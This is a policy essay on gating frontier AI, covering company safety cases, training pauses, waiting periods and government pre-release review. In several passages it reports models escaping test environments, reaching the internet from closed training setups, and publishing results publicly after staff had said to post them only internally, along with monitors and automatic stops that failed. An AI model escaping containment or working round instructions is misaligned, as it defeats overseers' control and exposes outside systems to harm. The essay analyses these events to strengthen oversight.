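Restricted access also helps the organisations that receive it. Anthropic's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. A large bank could search its own systems with the best available model while a small competitor could not. Anthropic chose its second group partly by how much harm an attack on each organisation could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash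 Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published selection criteria for an earlier restricted cybersecurity model.

Choosing by potential harm is defensible, since a flaw in a widely used operating system endangers small firms too. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and the roughly 200 organisations in the first two groups were at most about one in 1,000 of them. Developers could make the choice fairer by publishing their criteria and letting anyone who meets them apply. Anthropic moved in this direction in October by opening a programme to qualifying security professionals, with three levels of access.

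### Harms that rollback cannot reverse

Learning from use works well when the first failures are small. If a chatbot flatters its users or refuses harmless questions, the developer can correct it within days. In aviation, the first failure in service can kill everyone on board, as it did on the Lion Air 737 MAX. A second 737 MAX crashed before regulators grounded the aircraft.

Some misuse of AI could be hard to reverse. Switching a model off does not erase instructions that somebody has already saved, and nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Anthropic recognised this and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, relying on prevention rather than learning from use for the most dangerous subjects.

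Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic uses classifiers to try to detect this, but it cannot switch off a copy once one exists. Theft of the weights would be even worse. A thief who took them before 7 April would have had Mythos Preview before its public announcement, without qualifying for any access group.

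## The case for reviews before training and internal use

A gate at public release cannot prevent earlier theft of a model's weights, or harm the model causes during training, testing or use by the developer's staff. An AI agent can do damage by itself, because developers give it tools, computers and sometimes access to their own systems long before they sell it. Supporters of earlier reviews therefore want a recorded decision before a large training run starts, and another before staff begin to use the model.

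Events in 2026 made the case for reviews before training and internal use much stronger. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach in July was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so it would never have reached a release gate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models involved got past the controls isolating them, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments that summer, in some cases breaking into real systems.

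Staff using a model for ordinary work also ran into problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one case it published its results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole tasks as well as single actions, and then restored limited access.

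That episode shows that internal use needs a gate, but that the gate may not catch much, because a review would have relied on the same tests that missed the problem. OpenAI contained the problem because few people had access to the model, and the company was monitoring the model's work and could switch it off.

### OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases for training

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and first ran smaller training experiments to gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

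A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training made limited contact with the internet from an environment that OpenAI believed was closed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI had written a safety case for this run. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second was partly right. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, but OpenAI later found other requests that its monitor had not treated seriously enough. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours because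 the automatic stop failed and staff were unsure whether to intervene. OpenAI's public summary of the case covers preventing and detecting a breach, but not what to do after detecting one.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

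1. The training team writes a safety case covering three things: how it will train the model to behave as intended, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor the run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
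4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they immediately begin pausing every run that depends on it.

The fourth rule would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert, but the fifth would have if staff had followed it. By November, OpenAI had arranged for work to stop automatically whenever its monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet.

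Under the September guidelines, the head of safety alone can stop a training run. This veto is stronger than anything in OpenAI's procedure for releasing models, where the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some lead the research they are reviewing. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but no veto.

### The three stages of a model's life at OpenAI

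OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
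| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Several layers of containment, monitoring of all the model's work, and a central control that stops its output within 35 seconds |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, before it leaves isolation; then the same misuse filters as in the public product, and monitoring of all use |
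| External deployment | Whatever outside users connect it to | More safety tests, simulated attacks and a published report; for the most capable models, testing by outsiders and a review of alerts from internal use |

The move to internal deployment should get the most demanding review. During research, OpenAI relies on containment because, by its own account, it cannot yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their daily work, OpenAI relies less on containment and much more on the model behaving well. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees the process. An optional check is too weak for the stage at which a model gains access to the company's source code.

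### How these safety cases differ from established ones

Safety cases began in older industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share them. Safety engineers have since questioned how well the idea has been carried over to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. They write that a safety case, in the established sense, has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

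A safety case for a training run differs from one for an aircraft in two ways. First, it covers a system that nobody is deploying yet and that changes throughout the run. An aircraft maker can argue from the properties of a finished design, but the finished model does not exist when a run starts, so most of the argument has to concern the containment around the model. Second, aviation has a numerical limit on catastrophic failures as a standard for "acceptably safe", whereas OpenAI's reviewers have to judge what is acceptable for each run.

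In another respect, training is an easier case than public use, because developers choose the tasks, tools and network connections in a training environment. These choices define something close to an operational design domain, and engineers can test its boundary directly. September's incident happened because the boundary was not where OpenAI thought it was. Engineers are familiar with this kind of fault and the kind of repair it needs.

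OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. This is a fair caution about predicting a model's behaviour but a weaker reason to be vague about containment, since engineers could state in advance how many days of attack the containment environment must withstand.

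### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has delayed a model before pretraining, the earliest point at which a developer can hold one back. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely, and announced several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it.

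Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls. This delay was separate from the pause in general releases that Amodei announced in the same essay.

Both delays are holds rather than gates, since neither has a published condition for ending it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but people outside the company don't know what progress would satisfy it.

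The third step is an experiment with a fixed rule. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build successively better models without people taking part or understanding the process. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reported that Amodei wants regulators to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, but thinks 14 days is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait would also give people time to study the new model first.

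A fixed wait has a larger proportional effect as development speeds up. If researchers need 100 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 14 per cent. If AI shortens the cycle to seven days, the same wait triples it.

### A wait that an auditor could check

Anthropic decides when a model's training has finished and whether the model advances the frontier, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken its 14-day rule. A stricter rule would bar internal use of a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) until a fixed number of days after the developer had filed that checkpoint's hash with an auditor.

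A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The auditor can therefore record which model the developer registered, and when, without holding a copy that somebody could steal.

Suppose a developer finishes checkpoint A on 1 March and files its hash that day. A week later, further training produces checkpoint B, which needs its own hash and its own wait. (The dates and the emergency rule below are invented, but the waiting periods are Amodei's.)

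| Checkpoint | Hash filed | First use after 14 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 15 March | 30 April | 30 May |
| B | 8 March | 22 March | 7 May | 6 June |

On 10 March, attackers get into the developer's network, and engineers want to use the new model to find the flaw. An emergency exception lets the auditor approve one checkpoint for use by named people, for a single purpose, for up to seven days. The auditor approves checkpoint A, and five engineers use it from 11 to 17 March. They get it four days earlier than a 14-day wait would allow, or 50 days earlier than a 60-day wait would. Under the 60-day wait, they lose access on 18 March until the original date, which the exception does not change. If they retrain A during the emergency, the approval does not cover the new checkpoint.

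Longer waits will therefore produce more requests for exceptions, so the developer and auditor need to agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency. An attack on a hospital's computers probably should count, but a rival's product launch should not, although it may feel just as urgent inside the company.

The rule would also have to let staff test a checkpoint in isolation during the wait. Otherwise they would learn nothing about it in that time. A hash shows only what the developer has registered, so the auditor would need records of what runs on the company's computers to find out whether staff are using an unregistered checkpoint. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access similar to an employee's, so this kind of check is at least possible.

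### Why early work is cheaper

Faults are easiest to fix before the final training run, when a team that finds a problem in its training tasks or containment can still change the plan. After the run, the team may have to repeat months of computing, and by then customers and colleagues are waiting for the model. Royce's warning about faults found late in software projects also applies here.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in September. It decided to start a new training run instead of resuming training on the model involved in the incident, even though the training process had already been penalising the behaviour correctly.

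A small trial run can be worth its cost even if it is unlikely to find a fault. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a final run costs $100 million and a trial costs $2 million. If the trial has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise force the team to start again, it saves $10 million on average, five times its cost. It would be worthwhile at any chance above 2 per cent. The main weakness of trials is that some faults appear only in larger models, so a clean trial cannot replace monitoring during the full run.

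### What delays cost and what they achieve

One objection is that a company that waits will fall behind competitors that don't. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Many customers have little patience even for short delays. InfoQ quoted a reader who responded to Amodei's announcement by hoping Google would crush his company.

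The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time such delays gain. Its model suggests that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported. That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group expects much more from waiting periods:

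| Wait before using new models for AI research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's experiment covers only those of its own models that advance the frontier.

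If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, Anthropic's delay will postpone the danger only slightly, but the company will also lose little of its technical lead. The delay could still be worthwhile, because its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is long enough to block some ways of stealing the weights, and readers could judge the result if Anthropic published what it had fixed.

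The harder objection is that time alone does not produce better tests. A waiting period ends on a fixed date whatever anyone has learned, whereas a NASA review depends on readiness. If staff spend the 14 days running the tests they already had, they will probably miss the same things. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that 80 per cent of Nvidia works on verification and 10 to 20 per cent on design, and that AI companies do roughly the reverse. Zinner reports that Huang would not be surprised if proper testing multiplied the computing power needed to develop a model by ten. Huang's comparison is rough, but it shows why a waiting period needs people and computers assigned to use it.

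Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to do when tests remain poor. Amodei prefers to block training or deployment until safeguards catch up, because this gives companies a reason to improve them. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and doubts that today's methods can avoid contested judgements about risk. A date or a computing limit is easier to enforce than a safety case, but it applies equally to careful and careless developers. The two approaches can be combined reasonably well by setting a minimum wait that a safety case can extend but not shorten.

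Other critics think the whole effort is too small. Lifland argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence while trying to raise those standards.

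### Limits that several companies would share

If every leading developer stopped at the same point, none would lose its position by stopping. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), would base the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

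Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pachocki expects major new abilities when its logarithm falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. If this is the usual natural logarithm per token (a word or piece of a word), the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about one half, since e⁻⁰·⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached this range, without waiting to test the finished model for each dangerous ability.

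Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total logarithmic score of 91. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 180 scores about 0.51 and appears to be far beyond the limit. Companies could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

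Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew.

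Pachocki's version is closer to an engineering gate because he calls for a measurable limit and a concrete achievement that would let developers pass it. His examples include a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. But a developer that ignored a shared limit would gain the most from everyone else's restraint. If the limit had an exception for when rivals are less careful, as OpenAI's 2025 framework does, it would last only until one company broke it.

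## The case for government review before release

A government can hold every developer to the same limit, including one that would never agree to it. Its reviewers are also independent of the developer, unlike those at a company's own gates. But "review" covers different powers. Some authorities can refuse to let a product go on sale, some can only examine it, and others only receive documents about it.

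### What the law requires

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell AI software as a medical device in the United States. Many low-risk products are exempt, but the rest need FDA clearance or approval before they go on sale. Most such software takes a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to supply missing information. Manufacturers have recalled some AI devices after clearance, so clearance does not guarantee that a device is safe and effective. But each device has a stated use, such as finding strokes on brain scans, which gives reviewers a simpler question to answer than they would have with a general-purpose model.

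China's regulators can also refuse. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, the service cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical pass marks for the assessment:

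- The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample of ordinary questions.
- At least 90 per cent of its answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable.

A service could therefore answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That limit may be too lenient, but anyone can read it and dispute it, which was impossible with OpenAI's 91.5 per cent refusal rate for Astra. However, most of the document's 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. The filing rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

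The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. The provider carries out most of these assessments itself. An outside organisation called a notified body, which can refuse a certificate, must take part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

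Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not approve the release. The Commission can evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or recall it, but a developer acting in good faith may have released the model before the AI Office has read the full report.

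US states have mostly asked for documents too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both as transparency laws. Anthropic supported them and a similar one in Illinois.

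### What US federal programmes ask for

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

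Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing would be covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, and the order sets no waiting period before public release. It also states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government can therefore review a model if the developer agrees, but the order gives it no power to block its release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days rather than 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

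Developers still have reasons to take part. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions influence over who becomes a trusted partner and credibility with national security agencies. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much official structure it creates.

The order's main weakness is its coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Designation depends only on cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

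Outsiders cannot check how the government has filled in the details. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House decided to keep the scheme secret. In September, a coalition asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 5 May, the administration announced that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to their models before release, as the consultancy EY notes. Under these agreements, CAISI can examine the models but cannot block their release. It also has very little money for this work, about $15 million a year, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper from the think tank Third Way. De Mooy writes that soon after the June order, the administration reportedly told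 CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord left room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

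The accord had no deadlines until December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance by the same January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

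| Law or programme | What the developer does | What the authority can do before release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review of medical devices | Submits evidence for a stated use | Refuse |
| China's filing for public AI services | Tests the service and files it | Refuse |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Completes a conformity assessment, usually by itself | Usually nothing; in some cases a notified body can refuse a certificate |
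| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Sends a risk report | Receive papers |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publishes a framework and reports | Receive papers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Can offer up to 30 days' access | Look |
| CAISI agreements | Gives access voluntarily | Look |
| White House accord | Hires its own auditor | Nothing specified |

None of the US programmes in this table gives the government the power to block the release of a frontier model. Even so, in June 2026 the government forced one developer to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back a launch.

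### The shutdown of Anthropic's models

The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The US government issued it under export-control powers and barred foreign nationals from access, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern, and officials had described the suspected bypass only verbally.

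The bypass in the Amazon report essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic investigated and found that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the officials who withdrew the model within days, after Amazon alerted them, had not been involved in the earlier evaluations, according to Sexton. At a properly run gate, both groups of officials would have examined the same evidence before the launch, and somebody would have signed the decision.

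The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests.

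The order can reasonably be defended as an emergency measure to stop access before investigating. Officials had heard that someone had got past the safeguards on a very capable hacking model, and they could not know immediately whether the bypass was narrow. But Sexton objects that the administration never explained why it lifted the order or what had made the model safe. He also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such restriction.

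Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. This doesn't show that the administration was punishing the company, but the administration cannot easily rule that out without published criteria.

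Anthropic then offered the government much of what a formal review would provide. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised early access to the models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the tests. It also promised to report serious bypasses of safeguards quickly. These promises are useful but cover only Anthropic's models.

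### The customer-by-customer release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, before GPT-5.6 was released, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". It describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

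Two days later, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers.

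Under OpenAI's own rules, GPT-5.6 was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found flaws and some of the parts of an attack in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Officials held the model back before the government had to set its own classified threshold, which was due in August.

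It is unclear who made the decision. Stan traces the request to conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* names the Commerce Department, working with the White House. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which sounds much milder than Altman's account to staff. At NASA, a signed memorandum would record what was decided and by whom.

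Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders against cyberattacks. The company had agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. It had good reason to think so, because the government had just switched off a competitor's models.

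### The argument for a power to refuse

Amodei now thinks the government should have the legal power to block a release. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew exactly how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. Transparency laws would provide evidence in the meantime. He considers that stage over because Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

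He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers design them badly. His main proposals are:

- A qualified third party must test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests must cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
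- The government can block or reverse a release if the risk in one of these areas is unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers must meet strong security standards and report serious incidents promptly.

The third party could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei adds that if models become more like nuclear material than aircraft, governments may need stricter measures.

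The aircraft comparison supports the principle that a manufacturer should not have the final say. It is less helpful on how a regulator would decide, because AI has no equivalent of aviation's numerical limit on risk. It also shows that the power to refuse approval achieves little if officials do not understand the product. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not know enough about MCAS to see the danger.

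Sexton similarly argues that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, since US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but medicines and nuclear technology support his point. He wants a mandatory review of whether a model is safe to release, and would have the government block any model that fails. He sees two ways to organise this review.

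CAISI could decide whether a model can be released. It could use classified intelligence about threats, and everyone would know who was responsible for the decision. But government agencies can be slow, and a future administration could use the power to reward friends and punish critics. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to check developers' claims. They might work faster and be harder for the White House to influence, but the companies they audit would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information.

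The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, relies on private auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should go ahead.

Two later proposals go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a report by the news site Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Neither was law on 4 December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is slow for AI. Amodei thinks one or two more years of progress at the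 present rate would probably produce AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### Queues, China and centralised power

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, calls Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks expects models to wait in long queues for testing and approval while China, which will not accept the same constraints, catches up. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

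The worry about queues is realistic. In a hypothetical case, officials review three models at a time and spend 30 days on each, so they can review about 36 a year, but developers submit 48. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait about four months for its review to begin, a noticeable delay for software companies that now release a new model every few months.

The government can shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers or by reviewing only the most capable models. Amodei proposes the second option, and he told his critics that Anthropic tries to design rules that burden frontier companies while favouring smaller ones. A threshold based on computing power would exempt nearly all start-ups, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model. That exemption weakens the accusation that Anthropic is trying to shut out small competitors, though a company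 approaching the frontier for the first time would still find compliance harder than Anthropic would.

Sacks's argument about China is weaker, because Chinese regulators already require a filing and a security assessment before public release. Kahn also points out that some of China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Sacks could answer that Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says and do little to limit its hacking ability. He could be right, in which case an American review of hacking ability would place a burden on American developers that Chinese developers do not face. But Kahn notes that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

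A more troubling objection is that review would give the government too much power. Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and Sexton, who wants mandatory review, admits that an administration could abuse it. Other countries would also depend on the American government's decisions. Kahn reports that after the Fable 5 order, the British government began to assess what losing access to American models would cost its economy. Reviewers would accumulate secrets about the most capable models, and the Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target the systems that hold those secrets.

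The events of June make this objection a weaker argument against legislation, because the government used such power without a dedicated review law. A statute could at least define when officials may stop a model and let a court check whether they followed the rules.

### Thresholds, deadlines and appeals

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release. But she argues that without published thresholds, deadlines and appeals, a review is purely discretionary, and its outcome depends on relationships and politics.

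First, a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review. Governments have made such predictions possible for other sensitive technologies. US export rules published the key lengths at which encryption software was controlled, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, the usual public threshold is the computing power used in training, set at 10²⁵ operations in the EU's law and 10²⁶ in several American proposals. Such a threshold is easy to check, but developers can stay just below it or add dangerous abilities later through post-training that uses little computing power. De Mooy therefore wants it only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

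Officials can publish which abilities matter and what standard of proof they require while keeping the test questions secret, much as, under AMLAS, verification data is kept from developers. Secrecy would make the thresholds harder to game, a risk that officials might otherwise cite as a reason not to publish them.

De Mooy also asks for a time limit on the review and a fixed list of possible results, each with written reasons. A model could proceed, proceed with conditions, be released to a limited group, wait a set time for more evidence, or be restricted under a named law. This list is close to the four outcomes of an engineering review.

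Third, the government should publish how it chooses who gets early access. About 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria, and De Mooy fears that researchers and small firms will never be chosen. Fourth, a developer should be able to see the evidence against its model, apart from genuine secrets, and appeal the decision to a different authority. Finally, the public should learn at least how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

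Meeting these demands would not give attackers any useful information, and most would take little effort. They would also have helped in both of the summer's cases. Anthropic could have shown its evidence about weaker models to someone other than the officials who had issued the order, and OpenAI would have known what GPT-5.6 had to achieve during its 13 days of limited access.

De Mooy also warns that AI models that each pass their own review could still fail in untested ways when combined. Companies increasingly combine several AI agents that share information and use each other's output. She would therefore extend the review to whole systems and to the companies that assemble them.

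### What happens when time runs out

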